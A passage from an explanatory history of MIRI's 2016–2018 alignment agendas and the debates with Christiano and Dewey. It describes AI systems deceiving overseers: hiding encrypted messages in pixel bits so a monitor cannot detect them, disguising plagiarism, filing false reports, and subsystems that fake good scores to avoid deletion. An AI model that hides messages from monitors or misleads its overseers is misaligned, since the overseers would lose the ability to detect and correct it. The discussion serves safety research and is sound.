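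The first of those three returns to the tank story, in a version where the Soviet tanks are in sunshine and the American tanks under cloud. Taylor and colleagues wanted a learner that detects that it has never seen an American tank in sunshine and asks about it, rather than a way to find the mistake by looking inside the network. One existing method keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far and answers only when all of them agree. For an American tank on a bright day, the hypotheses "tank type" and "brightness" disagree, so the learner asks a person. This would have caught the error without anyone inspecting the learner's internals. But efficient versions exist only for simple kinds of hypothesis, and the guarantees require a correct hypothesis to be in the set from the start.

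### The informed oversight problem

The informed oversight problem, which Taylor and colleagues took from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, starts from an attractive way to train an AI. Nobody can write down everything people want, but a person can look at what a system has done and give it a mark. A reinforcement learner can then learn to do things that earn high marks. The difficulty arises as follows:

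1. The marks are useful only if the person can tell good actions from bad ones.
2. It seems enough for the person to be smarter than the system.
3. But some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. A system that writes novels could copy an old one and reword it, and the overseer would have to find the original among all the books in the world.
4. The overseer sees the novel and not how the system produced it, so a well-hidden copy gets the same mark as an original of the same quality.
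5. Training therefore rewards the copying.

Taylor and colleagues gave a second example, which they admitted was less plausible, to show that intelligence alone can't solve this. System A draws pictures of cats, and system B must make sure A is not sending secret messages to system C. A digital picture stores the brightness of each pixel as a number from 0 to 255, and nobody can see the difference between 142 and 143. The last binary digit of each number can therefore carry a message. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million of these digits, enough for about 20,000 words of English.

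In a picture with no hidden message, those digits would be random. If A encrypts its message with C's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message but not to decrypt it, the digits look random too. B can't distinguish the two cases, however clever it is.

### Reports and internal reasons

The remedy MIRI's researchers thought worth studying was Christiano's suggestion that the system produce a report along with each action. For a novel, the report might list the books it draws on. The overseer uses the report to grade the novel, and also grades the report on how informative it is, even when the information lowers the novel's grade.

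To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the system can write an original novel that scores 6, or copy one that scores 9 if the overseer doesn't know it is a copy and 2 if the overseer does. Without reports, copying scores higher, 9 to 6. Now suppose that a complete report adds 5. An original novel with a complete report scores 11, and an admitted copy scores 7. A copy with a report that omits the source scores 14 if the overseer is fooled and 2 if not. If the overseer catches the omission with probability *p*, the average is 14 − 12*p*, which is below 11 only if *p* is more than a quarter. The reports make copying less attractive, but the overseer must still be able to detect false ones.

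One question listed with Taylor's talk was whether the report would have the same problem as the story. This resembles Yudkowsky's 2013 objection to relying on an AI's account of itself. Taylor and colleagues added that it is unclear what form the report should take. A list of books would expose plagiarism, but not a hidden message or some other offence that nobody had thought of.

Transparency could help here by giving the overseer evidence that does not come from the system's own report. An overseer who could read how system A computes its pictures might find the step that encrypts the message, even though studying the pictures would never reveal it. Taylor and colleagues argued more generally that transparency could let overseers judge a system's internal reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself. They called neural networks powerful but opaque.

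They reviewed both ways of making systems readable. For inspection, they cited early methods for visualising what a network has learned, and methods that treat the system as a black box and estimate which inputs mattered to a decision, including the one that showed the wolf classifier was relying on snow. They said it was unclear whether black-box methods would work for highly capable systems. For design, they cited Bayesian networks and models simple enough for a person to read in full, such as a short list of rules for a medical prediction.

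In 2016, people at MIRI, including Yudkowsky, wrote that more transparent systems were "a good first step" towards oversight. But they considered the existing transparency methods preliminary and inadequate for the systems that worried them most. Nobody had yet dealt with systems capable enough to manipulate their supervisors or get round their checks, and they did not think researchers even knew what kind of guarantee to ask for.

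### An aid to oversight

None of the eight problems in the 2016 agenda has transparency as its heading. Transparency appears mainly as related work under informed oversight, where the suggestions for future research are all about reports. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the post that announced the agenda, gave transparency a larger part. It described informed oversight as designing more transparent machine learning systems that help operators understand why the system chose an action, though transparency there is still a means of helping an overseer.

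In the same post, MIRI said it planned to continue the old agenda alongside the new one, spending about half of its time on each. It repeated that a basic theory of reliable reasoning and decision-making could give very strong guarantees about advanced AI, and said that alignment would be much more difficult without one. Taylor and colleagues also described highly reliable agent design as a separate research programme. They took up the last two areas of the 2014 agenda, error tolerance and value specification, and left the theory of reasoning to that agenda. When MIRI compared the topics of the two agendas with those of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper led by Amodei and Olah, it matched informed oversight with a topic in that paper but with none in the 2014 agenda.

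The two agendas differ mainly in what they assume about future AI. Soares and Fallenstein wanted results that would hold for any advanced system, while Taylor and colleagues wanted results for systems like the neural networks of the time. But neither team started by examining a network. In *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, MIRI described its usual kind of problem as "if we had capability X, how would we achieve outcome Y?" In the 2016 agenda, the capability is a very powerful learner. A researcher who takes the learner as given will ask what to train it on and how to grade it, and may never need to look at its weights.

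### What became of the 2016 agenda

In August 2016 MIRI (2016) expected modest progress from Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch and two others, and said it was hard to predict breakthroughs in such a new programme. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI rated its progress in each area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), based on the largest technical result. It classed most of the machine learning work under error tolerance and value specification. It had predicted a 3 in both for 2016 but gave itself a 1 and a 2. Logical uncertainty, the area of *Logical Induction*, got a 5. For 2017 Soares predicted a 1 in both machine learning areas.

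These scores are evidence that MIRI's researchers found it easier to prove theorems about ideal reasoners than to make progress on the problems they had posed about learned reasoners, but not that MIRI had tried to read networks and failed, because its plans for informed oversight concerned reports.

While MIRI was losing confidence in the agenda, its senior staff had come to think that AGI would probably arrive sooner than they had believed. This made them put more weight on the agenda's main assumption, that AGI will resemble current machine learning. MIRI also planned to write about why a deep understanding of how AI systems' thinking achieves their objectives is likely to be critical for alignment, but it did not say there whether that understanding should come from theory, design or inspection.

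By July, MIRI (2017) had reported that Taylor and LaVictoire had left. MIRI wrote in *2017 in review* (2018) that the agenda's researchers had moved on to other projects on good terms. It still considered the problems highly important and regularly returned to them, but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other work.

Some of the concern about learned systems moved into agent theory. In early 2017 Taylor, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat were studying how an idealised method of prediction, which searches over all possible programs, might produce parts that pursue their own goals. MIRI later made this a category of its theoretical work, called subsystem alignment.

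## The 2017 debate over aligning learned systems

Before Taylor left MIRI in 2017, she tried to write down why its senior researchers and Christiano disagreed about what to work on. Christiano hoped to align whatever systems gradient descent and similar methods produced. Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein thought people should build powerful AI on principles they understood. Taylor put "MIRI" in quotation marks when describing the view those three shared, because people at the institute held differing views.

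She wrote one post about this disagreement and another about the reasons for highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the theoretical part of MIRI's research. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) linked to both. The HRAD post grew out of conversations with Soares and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford. Both knew the argument well, and their comments under the post show which parts of it they were ready to defend.

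### Search and hunches in AlphaGo

Taylor divided an AI system's reasoning into two kinds. Top-level reasoning works in a way the system's designers understand, such as by running a well-understood algorithm. Subsystem reasoning arises from the top-level reasoning, and by default the designers don't understand it as an algorithm.

AlphaGo, the program from the company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, does both. A Go player often has more than 200 legal moves, so no program can follow every line of play. AlphaGo has a neural network, called the policy network, which takes in a board position and gives each move a probability. A search algorithm then tries out possible continuations many thousands of times. At each position it picks the move with the highest value of, in simplified form,

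*Q* + *P* / (1 + *N*)

where *Q* is the average result of the continuations it has already tried through that move, *P* is the network's probability for the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.5 and move B a probability of 0.1. The search has tried A nine times with an average result of 0.40, and B once with a result of 0.45. Then A scores 0.40 + 0.5/10 = 0.45, and B scores 0.45 + 0.1/2 = 0.50. The search tries B next, even though the network gave A a higher probability.

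AlphaGo's designers can explain every part of that choice except the 0.5 and the 0.1. The network computes those numbers using weights set by training, and whatever it does to produce them is subsystem reasoning. Taylor thought this reasoning might involve some sort of prediction of what the moves lead to. But she attributed most of AlphaGo's strength to its search and to learning from self-play, not to subsystem reasoning.

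She also described cases in which it probably would, given enough computing power. A designer might breed game-playing programs by keeping those that score well and combining them. The top level here only selects, so if a program becomes good at planning, all of the planning happens inside that program.

Her other case was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that searches over all possible programs. It gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, drops every program that gets the data wrong, and predicts what comes next by a weighted vote of the rest. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs dominate. But a short program can simulate a universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in it. If those beings worked out that somebody was using their universe to make predictions, they could predict correctly until it suited them to lie. Although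 nobody can run Solomonoff induction and the story is strange, it shows that a procedure simple enough to define in a few lines can still produce reasoning that its users know nothing about.

### Five steps to a misaligned subsystem

Taylor used the phrase "good consequentialist reasoning" for skill in choosing actions by what they will lead to. People have it when they make plans that take years, predict what other people will do, or earn money now because it will be useful later. She thought the AI systems of the time did not. She then stated MIRI's main concern roughly as follows:

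1. The first AI systems capable of a pivotal act will be good at this kind of planning. (A pivotal act is one large enough to change the world's strategic situation, such as preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI.)
2. By default, AI development will not put good planning at the top level.
3. So the first AI systems capable of a pivotal act will have good planning in their subsystems but not at the top level.
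4. Planning in a subsystem will probably come "packaged with a random goal", in some sense, and this goal will not match human interests.
5. So AI development will by default produce systems with the wrong goals that are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt was most sceptical of the opening premise. He expected the first systems capable of pivotal acts to plan well only within certain domains, just as AlphaGo plans where to place stones but has no conception of the physical world. Some domains might be broad enough for a misbehaving system to do great damage, but he concluded that limiting a system's scope was a promising way to make it safer. Taylor was also somewhat sceptical of the premise, and thought it depended on how much general planning would help an AI project compete. Another commenter thought the argument did not need the premise, since a group of people using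 AI tools to choose a pivotal act would also be planning.

Neither Taylor nor Cotton-Barratt had strong grounds for the premise about the top level, and both thought it could turn out either way. Taylor's main evidence was that nobody had a theory of good reasoning and that theory usually lags behind practice. One commenter was quite sure that subsystems would become smarter than the top level, because networks would learn how to learn. The commenter also expected it to be hard to work out which algorithm such a network was running, since the algorithm would be "a pile of hacks" with no simple, complete description. This is a pessimistic answer to the feasibility question, but if right, it also undermines MIRI's hope that good reasoning had a simple core.

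Later developments favour the premise. Developers of large language models write the training procedure, but the models learn most of whatever reasoning they do.

Cotton-Barratt did not dispute that planning which isn't done at the top level must be done in a subsystem. AlphaGo may complicate this inference, because its moves come from the search and the network together, and neither would play nearly as well alone. A future system could also divide its planning between a part that people understand and a part that they don't.

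He had conflicting intuitions about the claim about random goals. He first thought that selection would push a system's goal towards something reasonable, but the Solomonoff example surprised him and made him less sure. Taylor replied that selection doesn't constrain goals much, because agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same things along the way. Suppose that a designer breeds programs to play a game and deletes the low scorers. One program aims at a high score. Another aims to keep running as long as possible and has worked out that low scorers are deleted. Both will play to win, so the designer can't tell them apart by their scores. Taylor allowed that the goal might match the task if a program's survival depended directly on its performance, but she thought this unlikely.

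Someone who could read both programs might tell them apart, which would be a strong argument for inspection. Taylor did not raise this possibility in the post.

Cotton-Barratt thought catastrophe was quite likely with extremely powerful systems and less likely with modest ones. He also thought the means to stabilise the world might arrive before the means to destroy it, and that many systems with different wrong goals would not necessarily cause a disaster. The reply was that such systems might find ways to cooperate.

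The argument is therefore less a proof than a set of claims that readers can dispute. One reader asked for specific examples, including toy ones, of how a superintelligent agent could fail in this way, and the only example given was Solomonoff induction. Taylor also acknowledged that even if every step were right, HRAD would not solve the whole alignment problem, because a system that does its planning at the top level still needs the right objective.

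### Four ways out

Taylor thought there were four ways to respond. One was for developers to build only limited AI systems, which people would use as tools while doing the planning themselves. She worried that this would be much less effective than a system that could plan for itself, because it would take a lot of human labour and people plan less well than a superintelligence would. The approach could still work if the important tasks don't need such planning, or if countries and companies coordinated so that faster competitors didn't overtake those who used it.

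Alternatively, people could hope that algorithms they understand will continue to do most of the planning, as in AlphaGo. AlphaGo's search already handles a small part of logical uncertainty without a formal theory, by guessing the result of a calculation too long to finish. Future algorithms might handle larger parts in the same practical way. Taylor said MIRI had a strong intuition that this would not happen, and that she was somewhat confused about the details.

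MIRI's approach was to discover the core of good reasoning through theory and make sure that people developed AI on that basis. She listed its research topics as logical uncertainty, decision theory, Vingean reflection and models of the world at several levels of detail. She admitted that nobody had cleanly argued that these were the right topics, and that the focus on problems like decision theory rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for.

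The last possibility was to accept that planning would happen in a subsystem nobody designed, and to find a way to align the resulting "messy" AI. This was the main part of Christiano's research programme.

Taylor listed neural network transparency as a research topic for people who hope that understood algorithms will stay dominant, but not as a topic for the theory route. The same list includes problems such as preventing side effects and making systems robust to new situations, which Taylor and colleagues and the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had discussed.

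The placement suggests that transparency is useful here because something else has already made the planning understandable. If a search algorithm does the planning, people already know how the planning works. They still have to give the search a good objective and check the learned parts that feed into it, and reading a policy network is a way to check where its suggestions come from. If the network does the planning itself, the reader has the much harder job of finding a planner among the weights and working out its goal, with no agreed account of what a planner or a goal would look like there. Taylor's post gives no reason to think that transparency could do this without a theory of agents.

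However, these were only examples, and she noted that the problem of giving a system the right objective matters on every path. It would be an overstatement to say she thought transparency was useless for systems whose planning happens in a subsystem.

Taylor defined subsystem reasoning as reasoning that designers don't understand *by default*, which leaves open a possibility she didn't discuss, that they might come to understand it afterward. Researchers later did this with a small network that had learned modular addition, working out reasoning that nobody had designed. If they could do the same for a network that plans, people would understand good planning without having designed it. They would still need to know whether the network's way of reasoning and its goal were safe, but Taylor's third step would no longer lead so directly to the fourth.

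### Soares on transparent boxes

Soares corrected Taylor's statement that MIRI believed in a small core of good reasoning that was important for making AI capable. He agreed that good reasoning probably had low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. The first million digits of π, for example, have low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print them.

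But Soares cared about this core because he thought that people who understood it would be better equipped to design systems in which the important reasoning happens "in transparent boxes rather than black boxes". He added that he would be noticeably less worried if people had to understand good reasoning before they could build a highly capable AI. In that case, anyone able to build a dangerous system would already have much of the knowledge needed to align it.

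Taylor replied that she had meant only that the core must appear somewhere in a highly capable system, whether or not its designers understood it. Soares found this plausible, but his argument did not depend on it. He expected that people could build an AI that reasoned well enough to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else without understanding what good reasoning is. He worried that such systems would be much harder to align.

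On this account, the success of deep learning doesn't refute MIRI's position, contrary to a common misreading, because Soares expected that people could build capable systems blindly. By transparency he meant transparency by design, which comes from designers who understand good reasoning. He said that such designers would be better equipped, not that everyone else was bound to fail, and he did not discuss whether people could come to understand a black box after building it.

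Soares had described his disagreement with Christiano in similar terms the previous October, when MIRI (2016) answered readers' questions. They differed over how hard it would be to align an AI without "a correct theoretically principled understanding" of how it reasons abstractly. Both regarded this as one of the central reasons they worked on different projects. Soares thought some of Open Philanthropy's other advisers did not consider it a core reason to accept or reject MIRI's research. He attributed much of the disagreement to mathematical intuitions that neither side had managed to put into words.

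### The network that predicts mathematics

Taylor's post was an attempt to put the disagreement between Christiano and MIRI into words. They agreed that a highly intelligent agent could have a silly goal, that advanced agents would by default seek resources and deceive their operators, that pushing a reasonable-looking objective to its maximum usually gives a bad result, and that patches tend to hide such failures without removing them. Christiano was no less worried than MIRI about what a badly trained AI might do.

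Participants in the debate differed over how to handle confusion about the mind. On the MIRI view, when something about the mind seems puzzling, people should look for the algorithm that would produce the puzzle. Otherwise, they will carry on without resolving their confusion. Taylor's example was a network that predicts mathematics.

Suppose engineers train a network on a million mathematical statements whose truth is known, until it can assign a probability to a statement it hasn't seen. In testing, about 70% of the statements to which it assigns 70% turn out to be true. The network is useful, but the engineers know no more than before about what makes a guess about an unfinished calculation sensible, because they don't understand how the network handles logical uncertainty. This matters when the system has to guess about something with no known answers to check against, such as how a smarter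 successor will behave.

Taylor contrasted this with minimax, the idealised search that Shannon described for chess. If a program approximates minimax, people can say it made a move for the same reason an ideal player would. In MIRI's view, designers who lack a similar explanation for a powerful AI should be suspicious of any claim that it is aligned.

An interpretability researcher might answer that engineers could inspect the mathematical predictor's internals and learn from them what good guessing is. Olah made a similar argument two years later as part of his case for reading networks. But the engineers would need a standard for recognising a good method, and MIRI had only just proposed one for logical uncertainty in *Logical Induction*. The example therefore suggests that theory is useful for reading networks as well as designing them. It doesn't show that theory has to come first, since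 researchers might improve both together.

### Christiano's case for working with messy systems

Christiano thought that almost every technical problem either has a workable solution or is impossible for a good reason. For instance, a learner can have good guarantees when new cases come from the same source as its training examples, but no such guarantee is possible when the source is clearly different, as in the tank story. So he alternated between proposing solutions and looking for proofs that a whole class of solutions must fail.

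Christiano applied this to the methods that AI companies were already using. Safety researchers are a small minority in AI and are unlikely to invent the most capable methods, so an aligned AI will fall behind unless it uses the methods that work best. He wanted a recipe that would turn any capable AI into an equally capable aligned one. If an unaligned system works because gradient descent finds weights that score well on competence, the aligned version should work because gradient descent finds weights that score well on both competence and alignment. The plan does not require people to understand the algorithm inside the weights.

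Christiano hoped that the extra work the recipe required would grow more slowly than the project itself. For example, if the recipe adds √*N* hours to a project of *N* hours, a project of a million hours needs another 1,000 (0.1%), and one of 100 million hours needs another 10,000 (0.01%). If the recipe always added 50%, a developer who skipped it would have a lasting advantage. He said that he had not seen strong arguments for such a constant proportion, but that both possibilities were quite plausible.

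Christiano hoped that a person could oversee a system that makes a decision every second, too many for her to check them all, if the system could reliably pick out the few unfamiliar cases for her to check. Eight hours of work on one decision in a million averages about 0.03 seconds per decision. She could also use earlier AI systems to help her. In a later discussion, he described a person who spends an hour on a task and trains an AI to do it in milliseconds. That AI can then spend an hour on a harder task and train its successor to do that in milliseconds, and so on.

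He also doubted that good reasoning had a simple core for MIRI to find. It might be as messy as biology, which has some broad principles, such as evolution, and a huge number of details that follow no simple rule. AI researchers have often tried to work out how people do something, idealise it and write it down, and this has not always produced the most capable systems. Deep learning suggested that letting a system learn its rules of reasoning usually works better than writing them by hand.

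This is good evidence about how to make a capable system, a point Soares had already conceded. It is weaker evidence about whether reasoning has a simple ideal form. Chess programs are also full of messy details, but people can still use minimax to explain what the programs approximate.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose work influenced MIRI's decision theory, was more pessimistic than either side. He thought that an aligned AI would be more complex than an unaligned one and would therefore take more resources to design, maintain and protect. He also thought that a proof that one kind of AI can't be aligned would cover only a tiny part of the possible designs. Christiano replied that such a proof would still be valuable, because he could use it to convince people that a particular research programme needed special care.

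Christiano acknowledged that he might already have found an obstacle of this sort. An AI could learn to predict how highly people would rate a translation, then search for the one with the highest predicted rating. A powerful search may find text that isn't a good translation but gets a high predicted rating because of errors in the prediction. He said this problem could well be insurmountable, in which case his most ambitious goal would be impossible.

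Another commenter asked whether anyone could be confident in a powerful system without a mathematical theory of why it is safe. Christiano thought so, and gave the example of a system that people had reason to think intelligent only to the extent that it imitated an intelligent person. The commenter objected that such a system would be merely human, and that a learned imitation might get something subtly wrong. Christiano accepted that some informal arguments, but not all, become unreliable if an AI might be hiding its intentions. He argued that a careful informal analysis could keep track of what the training was optimising and rule out that it had optimised the very signs people were relying on. This is the clearest rejection in the debate of the idea that safety requires a theory of agency, but Christiano based it on knowledge of the training process, not on inspection of the trained network.

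Taylor found all of these intuitions at least somewhat compelling, but she was still fairly optimistic about Christiano's approach and pessimistic about the alternatives. If his approach failed, she thought, the likely reason would be that finding one good AI system is far easier than turning every unaligned one into an aligned rival. She also thought the two programmes might fit together. Theorists could find principled ways of reasoning that were too slow to run, and Christiano's methods could turn them into practical systems.

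### Dewey's assessment

In July 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, tried to estimate how useful HRAD would be. In Dewey (2017), *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, he reported that he and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed cases for the research, including in conversations with MIRI. None of these persuaded him or seemed to capture MIRI's views very well, so he used a simple case, which was that people without a satisfying description of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes in designing one, and even minor mistakes may be catastrophic.

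He thought there was about a 25% chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. The closest examples to HRAD were Solomonoff induction and AIXI, an idealised agent that combines Solomonoff induction with planning. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, which he considered a much weaker benefit than MIRI was claiming. Someone could in theory describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but that might not help anyone understand how the network works or how it might fail.

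A large part of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look like the machine learning of 2017. Developers have since built their most capable systems by training ever larger neural networks, so that part of the estimate should now be smaller.

Dewey also noted how few AI researchers supported HRAD. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student had reviewed some of MIRI's papers for his organisation, Open Philanthropy, which had tentatively concluded that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. He gave the most weight to the views of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. A commenter pointed out that the four advisers on the MIRI grant (Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei) all had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. This is a reasonable concern about using their views as evidence,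 although another commenter replied that Christiano had initially pursued MIRI's approach before moving away from it.

Dewey thought there was about a 75% chance that a different approach, "learning to reason from humans", was more promising than HRAD. Most AI systems learn a way of making decisions as a by-product of learning to score well. He wanted developers to train the reasoning itself, using human examples and human approval. For instance, an AI that manages a company's accounts might reason that profits are down, that the company should cut costs, and that it should therefore stop paying into the pension fund and hide this from the auditors. A person who judged each step would reject the last one. The system could do serious harm only through a series of steps that people had endorsed.

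The approach did not need a perfect model of human judgement. Dewey borrowed Christiano's idea that the right behaviour is surrounded by a very large range of behaviours that are good enough, such as asking the user what to do and not manipulating her. He also hoped that systems could learn to notice unfamiliar situations and check with people before acting.

He did not give a higher figure because powerful systems might be harder to align if their rules of reasoning were learned rather than formal, because reliability might turn out to depend on some part of HRAD, and because little work had been done. One commenter added that Christiano's ideas might look better than MIRI's only because far fewer people had criticised them.

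Dewey roughly estimated that HRAD had a 20% chance of significantly helping to build aligned AI if it matured and researchers did relatively little other alignment work. Once he allowed for other work, his estimate fell to about 10%. He thought this was still enough to justify supporting some HRAD research at about MIRI's size at the time, particularly as other funders were likely to neglect it.

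Dewey proposed learning from people as an alternative to agent theory. He did not mention reading trained networks, but his proposal seems to need something similar. It works if people can become confident that a system really is reasoning in ways they approve of. A list of acceptable steps would have the same weakness as the reports in the informed oversight problem.

In the comments, one reader thought that HRAD might let people "peer inside the machine" and predict its behaviour with extremely high certainty. Dewey doubted that any approach would come close to the certainty of a proof. Christiano pointed out that MIRI's idealised reasoners also contain opaque parts, namely the many hypotheses they weigh, and that these can fail as badly as a trained network. He thought that one plausible solution was to find a way to look inside the hypotheses, and that this would probably apply to machine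 learning models as well. If he was right, agent theory would not remove the need for inspection.

### Which argument for theory?

Rice and Manheim later argued that people in this dispute were often discussing different claims, and they separated four arguments for HRAD. The most modest is that the research teaches people something useful, whatever its priority. The deconfusion argument is that becoming less confused about agency is necessary for alignment and may be enough even without an exact theory. The other two arguments require an exact theory, one for building an understandable agent and the other for predicting any agent.

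They read Christiano's remark about messiness as a denial that an exact theory exists, but thought Dewey was saying that such a theory wouldn't help much with real systems. They also suggested that some critics, including Dewey, had said MIRI aimed to predict any agent, although no MIRI researcher seemed to have argued for that goal.

Rice and Manheim also wrote that HRAD is the top priority only if AI safety matters, at least one of the routes from theory to alignment works, and safety research based on machine learning is unlikely to succeed. They classified interpretability as an approach to alignment separate from HRAD, so its supporters can challenge HRAD's priority by showing that the alternatives are good enough, without disputing MIRI's claims about reasoning.

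### Soares's reply to Dewey

Soares called Dewey's simple case a decent summary but changed the part about minor mistakes. He meant small, early design decisions that make the resulting system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the C programming language's convention of marking the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of recording its length. A program that copies text until it reaches a zero, without checking how much room it has, can write over other data in memory, and an attacker can exploit this by sending text that is too long. The choice looked minor in the early 1970s and was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

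He agreed that AIXI had had limited influence, and said this was because it combined ideas the field already used. He took the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as his models for useful theory. Bayesian reasoning helps engineers justify and choose methods in machine learning, and he expected a good account of logical uncertainty to help in a similar way. This is a more modest claim than the one Dewey had tested, since Bayesian probability is not a complete description of any AI system. One commenter illustrated the same point with temporal logic, which programmers use to state requirements such as "if a process asks for a resource, it will eventually get it". Temporal logic covers a single aspect of a program and leaves out its speed and screen design, but it can still prevent a common type of failure.

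Dewey asked which failures HRAD was supposed to prevent. Rice and Manheim quote Soares as answering that there is usually no simple match between a theoretical problem and a failure. MIRI expected a better general understanding of AI to help with many failures at once. Its examples included a system whose objective matches the intended one only while the system is weak, and one with an incentive to mislead its programmers.

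Soares did not think that AI software had to be bug-free or proven safe, or that catastrophe was the most likely result of a serious flaw. He thought that if a careful team failed, it would probably be because it never reached AGI, or because it built a plainly misaligned system and could not work out how to align it in a reasonable amount of time. In the second case, the team would already know that something was wrong, so tools for reading the network would help only if they also showed how to repair it. Such tools could make a bigger difference if the system was successfully misleading its programmers.

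## The 2018 programme to design transparent AI from scratch

In 2017, while Soares was defending HRAD to Dewey, MIRI began a different kind of research and hired software engineers as well as mathematicians to do it. That December, MIRI explained its strategy for the new research in a fundraising post, before it had described the research.

MIRI (2017) worked backwards from a good long-term future to what would have to happen first. One requirement was that the developers of the first AGI have "a strong white-boxed system understanding". They would know which problem each part of the system was solving and how the parts interacted, and they could account for all of the system's most powerful computation. MIRI compared this to secure software, whose designers can give a simple account of why it has no unforeseen vulnerabilities. The developers would also have to reject any change that left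 them unable to give such an account.

Gradient descent breaks that last rule at every step, because it changes the weights without anyone knowing what the new values do. After training, researchers might still work out what the weights do, but MIRI thought that, for most kinds of AGI, leaving alignment until after the system was built would cause delays of several years. A team with a one-year lead over its rivals could not spend four years studying its network before using it. MIRI therefore wanted developers to choose, early on, an approach that was relatively easy to understand.

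### An alternative to gradient descent

In November 2018, *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (MIRI 2018) described the research only through three broad themes. The post appeared under Soares's name, but he explained that several colleagues wrote parts of it and that he endorsed the result. The research grew out of separate ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, and Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of it about three years earlier.

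The most ambitious part of the programme was a search for new foundations for optimisation, "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go", to replace gradient descent. Optimisation here means searching for something that scores well by some measure. Gradient descent can train networks to label photographs, play Go or translate French. Soares wanted a method that would apply as broadly, and for some of the same reasons, but would be much easier to align. He did not promise that it would match existing methods in speed or efficiency, and he said that MIRI's algorithms would not be able to recognise pictures of cats any time soon.

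This is open to Christiano's objection that a safe AI will fall behind unless it uses the methods that work best. MIRI's answer, in its strategy from the previous December, was that a careful project with a large lead could use a slower but safer method. However, MIRI did not believe any existing project met its conditions. The new foundations would therefore have helped only if MIRI found them and a suitable project emerged with a large enough lead to use them.

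Soares's next theme was to find parts of cognition that can be "very transparent as cognition". A neural network is transparent as arithmetic, since anyone can check every multiplication, but they can't tell from the arithmetic what the network is thinking. Soares gave no example, but AlphaGo fits his description. People can read its search as reasoning, but not its policy network.

Soares ruled out a return to "good old-fashioned AI", in which programmers write down knowledge as symbols and rules. A programmer might write that birds fly, then add exceptions for penguins, ostriches and birds with broken wings, and never finish the list. People recognise a bird from many small cues that they couldn't write down, and Soares didn't want to cut MIRI's work off from that kind of thinking. Yudkowsky had rejected hand-written AI long before, although critics sometimes describe MIRI as having bet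 on it. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* pointed to a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that such systems would not become generally intelligent even on a computer the size of the moon.

The remaining theme was to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had previously tested in software. Soares did not say which problems.

Bensinger (2018), who worked at MIRI, linked to the post on LessWrong as *On MIRI's new research directions*, and two readers questioned the plan there. John Maxwell thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimisation" in two senses. Machine learning researchers mean finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function, as gradient descent does, while MIRI sometimes meant an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences, as a company does when it tries to take over a market. He was right that these are different, but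 MIRI was worried about how they connect. A search for low loss might produce an agent with aims of its own, and using separate words would make that worry clearer but would not remove it.

Charlie Steiner doubted that any choice of method could keep a model that recognises cats from being very complicated. He imagined a model made of units the size of a human thought, with few connections between them, and guessed that people still wouldn't understand it after it had learned to recognise cats. Researchers later tried something similar with weight-sparse transformers and still had to find out what the parts did. Steiner also said he wasn't clear what designing for transparency meant at that stage, which Soares's post didn't explain.

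### Programs that carry their own guarantees

Soares disclosed that MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and often thought about it using type theory. A type is a label for what a piece of a program takes in and gives back. Apart from a few deliberate loopholes, a Haskell function labelled as turning a whole number into a whole number cannot also delete a file or send a message, because functions that do such things need a different label. Someone can learn this from one line, without reading the rest of the function.

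MIRI (2019) said in a fundraising post that the work also benefited from experience with dependent types, which are labels that can refer to particular values. For example, a programmer can declare that joining a list of *m* items to a list of *n* items gives a list of *m* + *n* items. If she then writes a version that loses an item, the computer rejects the program. It would still accept a version that puts the items in the wrong order, because the label specifies only the length.

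A trained network also has a type, but the type shows only that numbers go in and numbers come out, whether the network diagnoses cancer or writes poetry. Programmers who use rich types know some facts about a program before it runs, which is a small-scale version of transparency by design. But the types guarantee only what somebody thought to specify, as Muehlhauser said of formal verification in 2013.

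The Haskell developer Edward Kmett joined MIRI in late 2018 to work on programming languages that would be efficient and allow strong guarantees of this kind. Soares considered that goal very ambitious. Kmett's languages and MIRI's choice of tools show what sort of guarantee its researchers valued, but not what their programs did.

### Why deconfusion was supposed to come first

Soares used "deconfusion" to mean becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He gave the example of being puzzled as a child that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, because subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 equals zero.

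The mathematician Georg Cantor's work removes the puzzle. Two collections have the same size if you can pair off their members with none left over. If you add eight new objects to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, you can pair the new objects with 1 to 8, the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on. Everything has a partner, so the size hasn't changed. Subtracting infinity from infinity, however, has no single answer. Removing all the even numbers leaves infinitely many, but removing every number above 8 leaves only eight. The child mistakenly assumed that "subtract infinity" had one definite meaning.

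Soares thought that people were similarly confused about how to aim a powerful AI at a goal, but could build such an AI anyway. Evolution produced human intelligence without any model of the process, and although it selected for genes that spread, people like ice cream and use birth control. He feared that developers would reach AGI in the same way, through huge amounts of gradient descent, and find that its internal targets differed from the ones they had trained it on.

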